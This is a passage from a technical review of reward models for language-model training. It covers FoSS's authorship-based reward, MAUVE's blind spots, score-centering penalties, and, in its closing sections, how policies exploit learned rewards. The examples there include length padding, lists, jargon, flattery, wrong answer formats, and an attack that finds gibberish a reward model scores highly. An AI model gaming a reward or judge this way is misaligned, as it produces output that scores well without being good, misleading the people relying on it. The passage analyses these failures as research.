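with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Each term is there to make up for a weakness in the other. The language model penalises broken grammar and abrupt changes of subject, but the texts it finds most probable are often repetitive and generic. The preference model can penalise those, because people rarely write that way. It knows only the kinds of text in its training pairs, however, and may give a meaningless score to a text unlike any of them. The language model would give such a text a very low probability.

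The balance between the terms depends heavily on $\alpha$. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, and the formula doesn't divide it by length. Take two continuations of 100 tokens, an ordinary one whose tokens have a typical probability of 1 in 20 and a repetitive one with 1 in 5. Their log-probabilities are about −300 and −161. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the preference model would have to put the repetitive text 139 points lower on the log-sigmoid scale to make up the difference. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it would need only 1.4 points. Xue and colleagues don't report the value they used, nor the values of $m$ and $\lambda$. (The one $\alpha$ with a value in their appendix, 16, is a setting of the fine-tuning method LoRA.)

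An exponent below 1 also has the side effect of making the target more spread out than the language model itself. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a continuation that is 100 times as likely as another under the language model gets only 10 times the reward from this term. Hu and colleagues instead used an exponent above 1 when they generated sentences, to concentrate on likely ones.

The flattening also favors longer texts. Suppose every token has 20 equally likely options. Adding a token multiplies the number of possible texts by 20 but, at $\alpha = 0.5$, divides each text's reward by only $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, so the total reward of all texts grows about 4.5-fold with each token. Under this term alone, an ideal sampler would nearly always write up to the length limit.

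### What the sigmoid's ceiling does

The table compares the sigmoid, which levels off at 1, with a reward that rises exponentially with the score. Both columns leave out the exponent $1 - \alpha$, which would bring the values closer together.

| Score $f$ | $\sigma(f)$ | $e^f$ |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,026 |

Suppose a language model assigns equal probability to a good text and a bad text, but the preference model mistakenly scores the bad text 10 and the good text 2. A policy that maximises reward always writes the bad text, with or without the sigmoid, because any lead in score is enough. A proportional sampler writes the bad text 99.97% of the time without the sigmoid and 53% of the time with it. Protection against extreme scores therefore requires both proportional sampling and the sigmoid's ceiling.

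But 53% is still far too high, because the bad text's share would have been under 1% with the correct reward of −5. The ceiling limits the size of the error without correcting it, and the reward is the sampler's only information about which text is good. If there were 100 such overrated texts for every good one, they would make up 99% of the output, even though none of them has an unusually high reward.

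There is no corresponding floor for low scores, because far below zero the sigmoid is nearly the same as the exponential, so a bad score greatly reduces the preference model's term. For an ideal authorship score with its zero in the right place, $\sigma(f) = p/(p + q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are again the probabilities that people and the initial policy write the text. Compared with its value for a text that both write equally often, $\sigma(f)$ is 1.8 times larger for a text that people write ten times as often as the policy, and 5.5 times smaller for a text that the policy writes ten times as often as people. The term therefore mainly penalizes writing typical of the initial policy, and only weakly favors writing typical of people.

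Hu and colleagues have some evidence that proportional sampling works better when the reward is faulty. Their model solved arithmetic problems with a calculator, and the reward came from a language model that could not distinguish good working from bad. PPO found sequences that had high rewards but weren't valid calls to the calculator, and it solved 30.6% of problems with three numbers. The GFlowNet solved 95.2%. Some of the difference probably comes from 50 worked demonstrations that the GFlowNet kept in memory and could replay during training. Such replay is difficult with PPO because it relies on fresh samples.

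### Two measures of the output

MAUVE, from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. A language model, GPT-2 Large by default, turns each text into a vector. An algorithm sorts all the vectors into clusters, 500 by default, and counts how many human and generated texts fall into each. This gives two distributions over clusters, $p$ for people and $q$ for the generator. For each mixture $g_w = w p + (1 - w) q$ with $w$ between 0 and 1, one then plots the point

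$$\big( e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(q \| g_w)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\text{KL}}(p \| g_w)} \big)$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The first coordinate falls when the generator writes things people don't, and the second when it fails to write things people do. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It reaches 1 only if the two distributions match, and Xue and colleagues multiply it by 100.

Across eight combinations of GPT-2 size and sampling method, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of which text was more human-like. It also correlated, at 0.96 for news and 0.89 for stories, with how hard the texts were for a trained classifier to tell from human writing. This weakens MAUVE as evidence here, because the preference model in FoSS is also trained to tell generated text from human writing. A higher MAUVE score therefore partly reflects the policy's improvement at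 what it was trained on.

MAUVE also misses some errors. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) reports that the clusters reflect a text's coherence but hardly change when every "a", "an" and "the" is deleted. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests MAUVE on passages from WikiText-103, the Wikipedia collection on which FoSS was trained, with ten tokens in each passage replaced by random ones. With GPT-2's vectors, the score dropped by 99% when the random tokens were at the end of the passage, but by only 1.3% when they were at the start. With vectors from another model, RoBERTa, it dropped by about 90% or more wherever they were. FoSS's policy and both parts of its reward start from GPT-2, so a MAUVE score computed with the default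 GPT-2 vectors could well share their weaknesses.

The diversity score measures repetition within a text. With $\text{rep}_n$ for the percentage of $n$-word sequences that are duplicates, it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{rep}_2}{100}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\text{rep}_3}{100}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\text{rep}_4}{100}\right)$$

again multiplied by 100. If 4% of two-word sequences, 2% of three-word sequences and 1% of four-word sequences are duplicates, the score is 93.1. A string of random words would score close to 100.

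### Results

Xue and colleagues removed each part of the reward in turn, and in another run they removed the phrases so that the policy could add only single tokens. They tested on WikiText-103, on legal texts that the policy had not trained on, and on WikiText-103 with a much larger collection of Wikipedia articles to copy from. Each cell lists MAUVE first and diversity second.

| | WikiText-103 | Legal texts | Larger collection |
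|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 31.65 / 92.48 | 32.17 / 93.00 | 33.79 / 92.51 |
| No preference model | 28.25 / 89.91 | 30.49 / 92.53 | 29.81 / 91.42 |
| No language-model term | 29.09 / 92.77 | 29.79 / 94.72 | 29.53 / 92.46 |
| Single tokens only | 29.61 / 65.72 | 28.62 / 81.44 | – |

For comparison, an ordinary fine-tuned GPT-2 had a MAUVE score of 23.43 on WikiText-103, and CoG, an earlier phrase-copying generator, had 26.14. The abstract gives an improvement of up to 12.5% over the ordinary model, but this is a difference in points (33.79 against 21.31), and the ordinary model's score had dropped after extra training on the larger collection.

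Both parts of the reward help in all three settings. The preference model contributes 3.4 points on WikiText-103 but only 1.7 on legal texts, where the language-model term contributes more. That makes sense, since the preference model learned what human writing looks like from Wikipedia. The results don't show how much each figure would vary between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

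The effect on diversity is harder to interpret. Removing the preference model lowers diversity by 2.6 points on WikiText-103, and Xue and colleagues conclude that the model inherently favours diverse text. The single-token version casts doubt on that, because it had the same two-part reward but scored only 65.72, compared with 93.22 for ordinary GPT-2. Its text was much more repetitive than GPT-2's, and the preference model didn't prevent this. Most of FoSS's high diversity seems to depend on the phrases.

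Xue and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of continuations by rating both texts from 1 to 10 for fluency, coherence, informativeness and grammar. It rated each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which FoSS was rated better, equal or worse.

| FoSS against | WikiText-103 | Legal texts |
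|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 53 / 19 / 28 | 56 / 23 / 21 |
| kNN-LM, which looks up similar passages at every token | 67 / 15 / 18 | 75 / 13 / 12 |
| CoG | 42 / 31 / 27 | 74 / 6 / 20 |
| Single-token GFlowNet | 55 / 29 / 16 | 49 / 24 / 27 |

FoSS wins every comparison, but its rivals rank differently under GPT-4's ratings and MAUVE. On WikiText-103, the single-token GFlowNet has the MAUVE score closest to FoSS's. In GPT-4's ratings, it loses to FoSS by more than the ordinary GPT-2 does, perhaps because its text is repetitive. On legal texts, the order of those two models is reversed.

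Xue and colleagues used GPT-4 instead of human raters throughout, citing earlier work in which it agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. None of GPT-4's comparisons included the versions with part of the reward removed, so the evidence for the preference model comes from MAUVE and the diversity score.

In one published example, the opening describes a film crew on a studio backlot. FoSS continues writing about filming, while the ordinary GPT-2 switches to a list of streets. But FoSS's two sentences use "several years" and "the same location" twice each, and neither part of the reward measures whether the filming took years. On a medical exam with four options per question, FoSS picked the right one 25.27% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

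### The runs that are missing

Xue and colleagues trained the preference model on the initial policy's continuations and do not report a run in which they retrained it as the policy changed. Such a run would show whether the trained policy had learned to write more like people or to produce texts that the outdated preference model scores too highly.

The paper also reports no run without the squared-sum penalty, so it is unknown whether the scores would have drifted far from zero without it. If they had drifted far above zero, $\sigma(f)$ would have been close to 1 for every text, and FoSS would have behaved much like the version without a preference model, which scored about 3.4 MAUVE points lower on WikiText-103 in the ablation. If they had drifted far below zero, the ceiling would have had no effect.

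## Does score centering improve results in experiments?

Several other teams have trained preference models with and without some form of centering. The benefit depended on the penalty and on how the scores were used. A sum-of-squares penalty improved best-of-$n$ selection. The squared-sum penalty left accuracy on pairs from the same prompt unchanged or slightly worse, but it made a large difference when scores had to be comparable between prompts. None of these experiments paired human references with policy samples, so their results apply to that case only by analogy.

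### A test on mathematical web pages

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test, training on web text with the sum-of-squares penalty. Their training set had only 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 passages, each split into a prompt of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024. In a batch of 32 passages, the network scores every continuation against every prompt, and each prompt's own continuation should outscore the other 31, which gives 992 comparisons. Each continuation is preferred for its own prompt and dispreferred for the other 31, so the network has to learn which continuation fits which prompt, not just which continuations are good in general.

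To isolate the effect of centering, the experiment compared a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with and without the penalty. The table gives the gains in percentage points over the same model before training. The first four rows come from RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark with six subsets, including one for mathematics and one for safety. The last row is for best-of-$n$ on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

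| | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Safety | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Other subsets | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| RewardBench 2 average | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Best-of-$n$ on GSM8K | 2.8 | 5.4 (5.2 in the paper's text) |

The uncentred model has the higher gain in each group of subsets but the lower average gain. This is possible because each figure is the highest value reached during training, and different subsets can peak at different times. If the six subsets count equally, the uncentred model's separate peaks average 9.5 points, which is 3.1 more than its highest average at any one time. For the centred model, the difference is 0.9 points. It helps if the peaks coincide, because a developer has to pick one version of the model.

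The 1.3-point difference in the average is small, though, and Fan and colleagues report no repeat runs for this comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same centred configuration gains 16.1 on mathematics and 5.4 on safety, compared with 16.4 and 5.7 in this table. Batch size and the choice of where to split passages had larger effects. The average gain fell from 7.7 to 1.0 when they used batches of 8 instead of 32, and to 0.8 when they split passages only at the ends of sentences.

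The best-of-$n$ result is more convincing. An 8-billion-parameter Llama policy wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, and the preference model chose one. With centering, accuracy rose with $n$ and then leveled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small $n$, then fell until it was worse than choosing a solution at random. The gains in the table use each model's best accuracy at any $n$, and therefore understate the gap between the two models at $n = 32$.

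### Why best-of-n improved

Adding the same offset to every candidate's score doesn't change which one best-of-$n$ picks, so a better offset can't explain this improvement. Smaller margins alone can't explain it either, because halving every score would leave the same candidate on top. The penalty must have changed the order of the candidate solutions, particularly near the top.

Fan and colleagues suggest that centering removes spurious high scores. This is plausible because the penalty rises faster as scores get more extreme. At their coefficient of 0.01, raising a score from 1 to 2 adds 0.03 to the penalty, while raising it from 9 to 10 adds 0.19. Training with the penalty therefore discourages extreme scores. Without it, a few bad solutions may get very high scores, and the more solutions the policy writes, the more likely it is to produce one of them.

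The scores on held-out text fit this account. With centering, the margin between true and mismatched continuations levelled off at around 4, which is far below the margin without centering and close to the 3.36 calculated earlier for an isolated pair. But steadier training could also have changed the order of the solutions, and comparing two runs can't show which explanation is right. A third run that penalised only the margin, leaving the offset free, would show whether centering the scores around zero contributed to the result.

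The result may therefore not hold for the squared-sum penalty, which is zero when a pair's scores are 10 and −10. In batches with 31 dispreferred texts per prompt, that penalty would still shrink the differences among those texts, as explained earlier, so it might provide some of the benefit. This effect would probably be weaker with one policy sample per human reference.

The preference model in this test was also weak. After training with centering, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 36.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 74.7% for a model of the same size trained on curated comparisons. Extreme scores may be less of a problem with better labels.

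Fan and colleagues did not train a policy with the uncentred model, but as a control they ran GRPO with a preference model whose final layer was still random. With this reward, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter policy on the MATH benchmark rose from 26.8% to 39.9%, compared with 42.0% with the trained preference model. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on what the preference model had learned from web text.

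### A penalty on the whole batch

Hong and colleagues wanted to limit the spread of the scores, with the zero as a means to that end. Leaving out the constant $b$, a score is the product of three factors:

$$r(x, y) = \|w\| \, \|h(x, y)\| \cos \psi$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between the final layer's weights $w$ and the hidden state $h$. In their training runs, $\|w\|$ stayed close to its initial value of 1, so growing margins had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of the two texts in a pair did grow during training, and it grew much more for some pairs than for others. Hong and colleagues blame this unevenness for the model's poorer performance on unfamiliar text.

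Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds $\lambda$ times the following penalty to the loss for a batch of $|B|$ pairs:

$$\left( \frac{1}{2|B|} \sum_{i=1}^{|B|} \big( r(x_i, y_{w,i}) + r(x_i, y_{l,i}) \big) \right)^2$$

This is the square of the average score in the batch, a much looser constraint than the squared-sum penalty. If one pair scores 7 and 5 and another scores −5 and −7, the average is zero, so this formula gives no penalty, even though the two prompts' offsets are 12 apart. It also pushes every score in the batch equally hard, however extreme the score is.

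But the gradient that Hong and colleagues derive doesn't match the formula. In their gradient, the penalty's term for each text is proportional to that text's score, as it would be for a sum-of-squares penalty with coefficient $\lambda/2$. It's unclear from the paper alone which version they used in training. Their results suggest a sum-of-squares penalty, since the length of the hidden states varied much less with the penalty than without it.

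The first experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. Four smaller models, of 1 to 3 billion parameters, were each trained with four random seeds on ArmoRM's preferences within 51,200 pairs of answers. Accuracy was the share of pairs that a model ordered as ArmoRM did. When the language models that wrote the training answers wrote new answers to the same prompts, the centering penalty changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It helped more when both the prompts and the language models were new. It then raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 79.4% to 80.5%, and the Llama model of that size improved by about as much. The two smaller models gained less than a percentage point.

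Two of the losses they compared it with also fix the zero. One adds $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w)) - \log \sigma(-r(x, y_l))$ to the Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the scores of preferred texts above zero and those of dispreferred texts below it, and so also widens the margins. The other divides the margin by $\sqrt{r(x, y_w)^2 + r(x, y_l)^2}$, so for a given margin the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal and opposite. Both did worse than the plain Bradley–Terry loss for every network on every test set. They also differ from it in other ways, but fixing the zero clearly isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy.

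### Less weight on style

The abstract of Hong and colleagues' paper reports a gain of more than 5% on complex preference prediction tasks. The gain comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of answers separately from their content. The better answer has the more appealing style in easy pairs, the styles match in normal pairs, and the worse answer has the more appealing style in hard pairs. The table gives the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter models in percent.

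| $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

Accuracy on hard pairs rises by up to 7.9 points, but accuracy on easy pairs falls by up to 6.5, and the overall score doesn't change. Accuracy on normal pairs fell slightly, when it should have risen if the penalty had made the model better at judging content. The penalty seems to have made the model rely less on style without making it better at anything else. The model in the first row is a published model that another team trained on the same data, so its training may have differed in other ways. Such differences can't explain the trend across the other three rows.

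That could still be valuable, because Hong and colleagues cite evidence from the benchmark's creators that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy trained on the reward will perform. It would be interesting to test the penalty on a model trained on authorship, where style is probably the most reliable clue to the right label.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with REINFORCE Leave One Out, once with the published model as the reward and once with the $\lambda = 0.001$ model. The abstract reports 40% shorter answers and a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a policy's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. The answers were 40% shorter than those of the policy before reinforcement learning, and 39% shorter than those of the policy trained on the published model. The 7% compares the two trained policies, whose win rates after correcting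 for length were 9.02% with the $\lambda = 0.001$ model and 8.41% with the published one. The difference is only 0.61 percentage points, and the paper gives no margin of error. The change in length is much harder to attribute to chance, and it fits a reward that depends less on style.

These runs also show how far an offset can drift in practice. During training, the policy's average score stayed roughly between −11 and −5 with the published model, and between −1 and 1 with the regularised one. REINFORCE Leave One Out cancels the offset, so the difference in location didn't affect the policy. The difference in spread may have affected it, because the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation and both runs used the same $\beta$. The policy trained on the narrower scores was therefore in effect under a heavier KL penalty. Hong and colleagues don't report a run in which the two rewards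 have the same spread.

The same caveat applies to a smaller experiment that again used ArmoRM as the true judge. The policy's ArmoRM score stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain reward but kept rising with the regularised reward.

### Accuracy within a prompt

The squared-sum penalty, which Eisenstein and colleagues introduced to make the scores of several models comparable, has not been shown to improve accuracy and may reduce it. In *BaseReward*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model that scores answers about images as well as text. They trained on about 200,000 pairs with coefficients from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy generally fell as the coefficient rose, so they left the penalty out of their final model.

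The benchmarks only test whether a reward model can pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. An offset shared by all the answers' scores cancels in these comparisons, so the centering penalty could not improve results by fixing the offset. It could still worsen them by making the scores less extreme.

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the effect more precisely in *PerSPL*, where they trained preference models that adapt to individual users. They penalised the squared mean of a pair's scores instead of the squared sum, so their coefficient of 0.01 is equivalent to 0.0025 on the squared sum. Over five seeds, the penalty changed accuracy on held-out pairs by −0.02 points (95% interval ±0.14) on HelpSteer2, a set of rated chatbot answers, and by 0.00 points (±0.36) on Reddit summaries.

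The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs even fell slightly at this strength. At a coefficient of 1, equivalent to 0.25 in the squared-sum form, it rose by 0.066 on HelpSteer2 and 0.078 on the summaries. This suggests that the findings differ because only a strong penalty does harm. But Xu and colleagues trained only a small final layer on top of a fixed network, so the penalty could not alter the network's hidden states. Even a weak penalty might have a different effect on a fully trained network.

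Hugging Face recommends a value of 0.01, which lies between these two strengths. For results with this option, its *TRL documentation* refers developers to pull request 1932 in the library's code repository.

### Accuracy across prompts

Xu and colleagues used the scores in a way where the offset doesn't cancel. Each user supplies only a few comparisons, but many single responses are unlabelled. Their method first trains a model on the comparisons. For each user, it then fits a rising curve that converts a response's score into the probability that it would be the preferred one in its pair. The method labels responses with a clearly high or low probability and discards the rest, then trains a freshly initialised model on the comparisons and the new labels together. Each user's curve is the same for all prompts, so if one prompt has a high offset, the method will label even its bad responses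 as good.

A short derivation shows how the offset enters. Let $m$ be the mean score of a pair and $d$ its margin, and let $\tilde m$ and $\tilde d$ be those of a second pair drawn independently for the same user. The preferred text of the first pair then leads the dispreferred text of the second by

$$\frac{d + \tilde d}{2} + m - \tilde m$$

Swapping the two pairs reverses the sign of $m - \tilde m$ and leaves the rest unchanged, so to first order its effect on the average loss is zero. What remains comes from the curvature of the loss, which is never more than 1/4. This leads to the bound

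$$L_{\text{cross}} \le L_{\text{BT}} + \tfrac{1}{4} \text{Var}(m)$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the average loss within pairs and $L_{\text{cross}}$ the average loss across them. Take the earlier example of two prompts, one with scores of 7 and 5 and the other with −2 and −4. The loss within each pair is 0.127, but averaged over all four ways of matching a preferred text with a dispreferred one, it is 1.81. Centering both pairs reduces it to 0.127.

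For new prompts, the network has to achieve this without both texts as input. With a linear scorer, the penalty reduces the weight on features that the two texts of a pair share, such as the subject of the prompt. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the features follow a certain Gaussian model, a small penalty of strength $\lambda$ generally improves the classification of single responses in proportion to $\lambda$, while the loss on pairs rises only in proportion to $\lambda^2$. The loss on pairs rises this slowly because the unpenalised solution already minimises it.

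The table gives accuracy on pairs from the same prompt, in percent, for users whose comparisons were part of the training data.

| Training data | HelpSteer2 | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons, not centred | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Comparisons, centred | 70.9 | 69.1 |
| Comparisons and new labels, not centred | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| Comparisons and new labels, centred | 71.6 | 70.9 |

Without centering, the new labels lowered results by 4.4 points on HelpSteer2 and 6.5 on the summaries. With centering, they raised results by 0.7 and 1.8 points. Users who joined after the main training gained less, at most 0.6 points on average in any setting. Much of the benefit of centering here therefore comes from preventing the losses seen without it.

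This is also the closest evidence on a reward like the one in FoSS. To train on the new labels, Xu and colleagues apply the log-sigmoid to a single score, as FoSS does, after subtracting a threshold for the user. However, the damage in their experiment came largely through wrong labels. FoSS has no labelling step, so an uncentred score might do less harm there, or a different kind of harm.

This result is consistent with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that removing the offsets made a selection of responses worse. They judged responses by ratings on an absolute scale, and the offsets carried some information about those ratings. In Xu and colleagues' method, by contrast, the labels mark whether a text is the better of two answers to the same prompt. Each pair has one preferred and one dispreferred text, so an offset carries no information about the label and only adds noise.

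## How do text generators exploit these rewards?

A preference model learns from one collection of texts and then scores another. With authorship labels, it learns from human references and samples that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy, and its new texts may resemble neither group. The Bradley–Terry loss does not ensure that the network scores these texts correctly, so it will underrate some and overrate others. Underrating does little harm because the policy only writes those texts less often, but an overrated text becomes more probable each time the policy samples it during training, so overrated texts build up in the output.

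Best-of-$n$ has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the true quality of a policy's texts is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the preference model adds an independent error of the same size. On average, the best-scoring of 16 texts will score 2.50 above the mean, but only 1.25 of that will be quality and the rest will be error. Selection still helps in this example, but it does harm when the errors are worst among the highest scores. This probably happened with Fan and colleagues' uncentred model, whose choices became worse than random as $n$ grew.

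Score centering can't prevent this by setting the offset, because an overrated text keeps its lead when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that the training pairs only weakly determine how a reward model scores unfamiliar texts. For each task and network size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in the random seeds used for pretraining and fine-tuning. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the largest models were almost equally accurate, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different summaries first out of 16 more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

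### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked by hand for ways the trained policies' texts differed from both the starting policy's texts and the preference data.

| Task | Change in the policy's texts | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answers | About 50% contain lists | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers contain lists |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubles | Preferred summaries are slightly longer |
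| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post doubles | Preferred summaries copy slightly more |
| News summaries, trained for factual accuracy | Summaries get shorter and contain fewer numbers | – |

Copying was measured by the longest sequence of characters, not necessarily adjacent, that the summary shares with the post. For summaries of posts, training amplified a weak preference already in the data. The lists are harder to explain, because preferred and rejected answers contained them equally often. Perhaps lists tend to appear alongside something that raters do like, and the networks learned to score lists highly as a result. The news summaries are the easiest to explain, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

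The policies exploited the reward models for chat and Reddit summaries even though these models had the squared-sum penalty. The policy also exploited the factuality reward, although that reward's labels had already fixed its zero point.

In some runs, these changes lowered the policy's score from a larger reward model while the training objective was still improving. Scores from a separate language model used as a judge showed more such declines, perhaps because the judge was not trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and so didn't share their errors.

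### Length, format and jargon

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting writing style, especially length, as the most common form of reward hacking. Part of the cause is the comparison data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets, so a network could predict these choices better than chance from word count alone.

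They also trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style separately from content. The model ordered 87.6% of pairs correctly when the better answer also had the richer style, and 70.6% when the styles matched. When the worse answer had the richer style, accuracy was 42.4%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Some of this reflects what people like. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises evidence that raters and reward models both favour lists, bold text, links, emojis and answers that agree with the user's views. To separate shared tastes from the models' own errors, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's choices with those of reward models on pairs of answers constructed to differ in one feature. The two came closest on structured answers, with a miscalibration of about 15%,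 compared with over 50% for vague answers and for jargon. So readers may roughly want the lists that a policy learns to write, but probably not the jargon.

Policies trained for creative writing can exploit a reward model by padding their responses. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO on a reward model that outputs a single score wrote responses averaging 1,872 in length, compared with 1,251 for a version trained only on examples. The GRPO-trained policy's responses also contained more than three times as much superfluous explanation that justified or praised the writing. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), training penalised repeated sentences and phrases, so the policy sometimes reworded a passage and used it again. It also inserted sophisticated terms that the reward model scored highly, whether or not they were needed.

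An answer's format can matter more than its content. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained on three different reward models scored exactly zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because they put every answer in the format of another mathematics benchmark instead of after the marker the instructions specified. The zero therefore reflects the reward models' failure to account for an explicit instruction rather than the policies' ability to do arithmetic.

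Language models that act as judges have similar weaknesses. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a policy trained to continue conversations, with a 3-billion-parameter model as the judge. The policy wrote implausibly long replies, repeated recent turns word for word and put several alternative replies in parentheses. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training. This is consistent with the policy having adapted to its training judge's errors, although a stronger judge may simply make fewer errors.

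The most extreme overrating comes from a deliberate attack. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained a policy to find meaningless text that a reward model scores highly. The gibberish scored above 30, while answers by GPT-5 averaged 17.48. When cut off after 1,792 tokens, the same texts scored only about 7, and nearly all of the increase came with the last 256 tokens. A simple length bias would have raised the score steadily as the text grew. Ordinary training may never produce such texts, but they show that a reward model can give a high score to text no reader would call good.

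### Traces of authorship

A reward model trained on authorship labels rewards any feature that is more common in human references than in policy samples, whether or not readers care about it. For example, the references may be longer, or use curly quotation marks where the policy uses straight ones. They may also cover many subjects while the samples drift towards a few.

Developers can easily create a trace by accident when they truncate text. Suppose a developer cuts every human passage to a fixed length, so that 90% of the references stop mid-sentence, while only 30% of the policy's samples do. A text that breaks off then gains $\log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10$ in reward, and one that ends properly loses $\log(0.7/0.1) = 1.95$, so breaking off scores 3.04 points higher. At $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy stops mid-sentence 90% of the time, as the references do. At $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 99.5% of the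 time.

Such a trace also makes it harder for the reward model to learn anything else, because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the margin widens. If formatting alone produces a margin of 5, the gradient for learning from other evidence in the pair, such as whether the passage makes sense, is about a seventieth of its initial size. Accuracy on held-out pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because those pairs contain the same trace.

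In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) raised this concern about rewards learned from demonstrations, which are example answers from a person or a stronger model. They argue that if the preferred texts come from one source and the dispreferred from another, the network may learn differences in verb usage or response format instead of quality. They tested the idea with best-of-$n$ on helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, using GPT-4's answers as demonstrations.

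One reward model learned to distinguish those demonstrations from samples of the initial policy. Another learned to distinguish the initial policy's samples from those of the same policy after fine-tuning on the demonstrations, so both kinds of text came from closely related models. Independent reward models rated the answers selected by the second model higher. This supports the argument but isn't conclusive, because both models selected from samples of the fine-tuned policy, and only the second had been trained on such samples.

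### Experiments with authorship as the reward

There is little direct evidence of what a policy does with such a reward. The best experiment is in Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, although the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 rather than humans. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter policy on these demonstrations, then trained it further with a reward from a logistic classifier rather than a large network. The classifier learned to separate demonstrations from the policy's answers using eight features of an answer, including ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness, its mix of topics and its length. The reward was the log-sigmoid of the classifier's score.

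The classifier is simple enough that its errors are visible. It was meant to reward answers that resemble the demonstrations, but it gave longer answers higher scores for both audiences in the experiment, adults and children. With the classifier frozen, the policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, far above the demonstrations' average of 532. Over that range, the classifier's length terms alone add about 2.4 points to the score for adults and 2.0 for children.

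By the end of training, a randomly chosen demonstration outscored a randomly chosen answer from the policy only 7.6% of the time, so the classifier usually rated the policy's answers as more typical of GPT-5.1 than GPT-5.1's own. But with a language model as judge, the policy's win rate against the original chat model fell from 79.0% before this training to 58.1% after it. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features and repeated the procedure, the win rate was 83.7%, so the policy does seem to have exploited the reward mainly through length. A policy that started from the original chat model did not drift in the same way, which suggests that the outcome depends on more than the reward.

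The log-sigmoid didn't stop the generated texts from getting longer here, even though it flattens at high scores. This may be because GRPO's standardisation magnified the small differences that remained.

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used replies by human annotators to train a reward model that judged whether a person or a language model had written a reply. They then used the reward model to train a chat companion. When the reward model learned from replies without the preceding conversation, it relied on style, and the companion produced replies that sounded human but didn't fit what the user had said. They call this a typical form of reward hacking but don't report how often it happened. *Detection Avoidance Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that text became much less coherent when a detector's output was the reward and no further rules applied.

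None of these experiments used the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of human references and policy samples. Using it would probably change the traces little, because a model trained with a pairwise loss learns whatever separates the two sources, as a classifier does. A large network can detect many more traces than a model with eight features, but it is harder to inspect, so nobody could read the fault from its weights as Wiliński and colleagues did.

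### How quality rises and then falls

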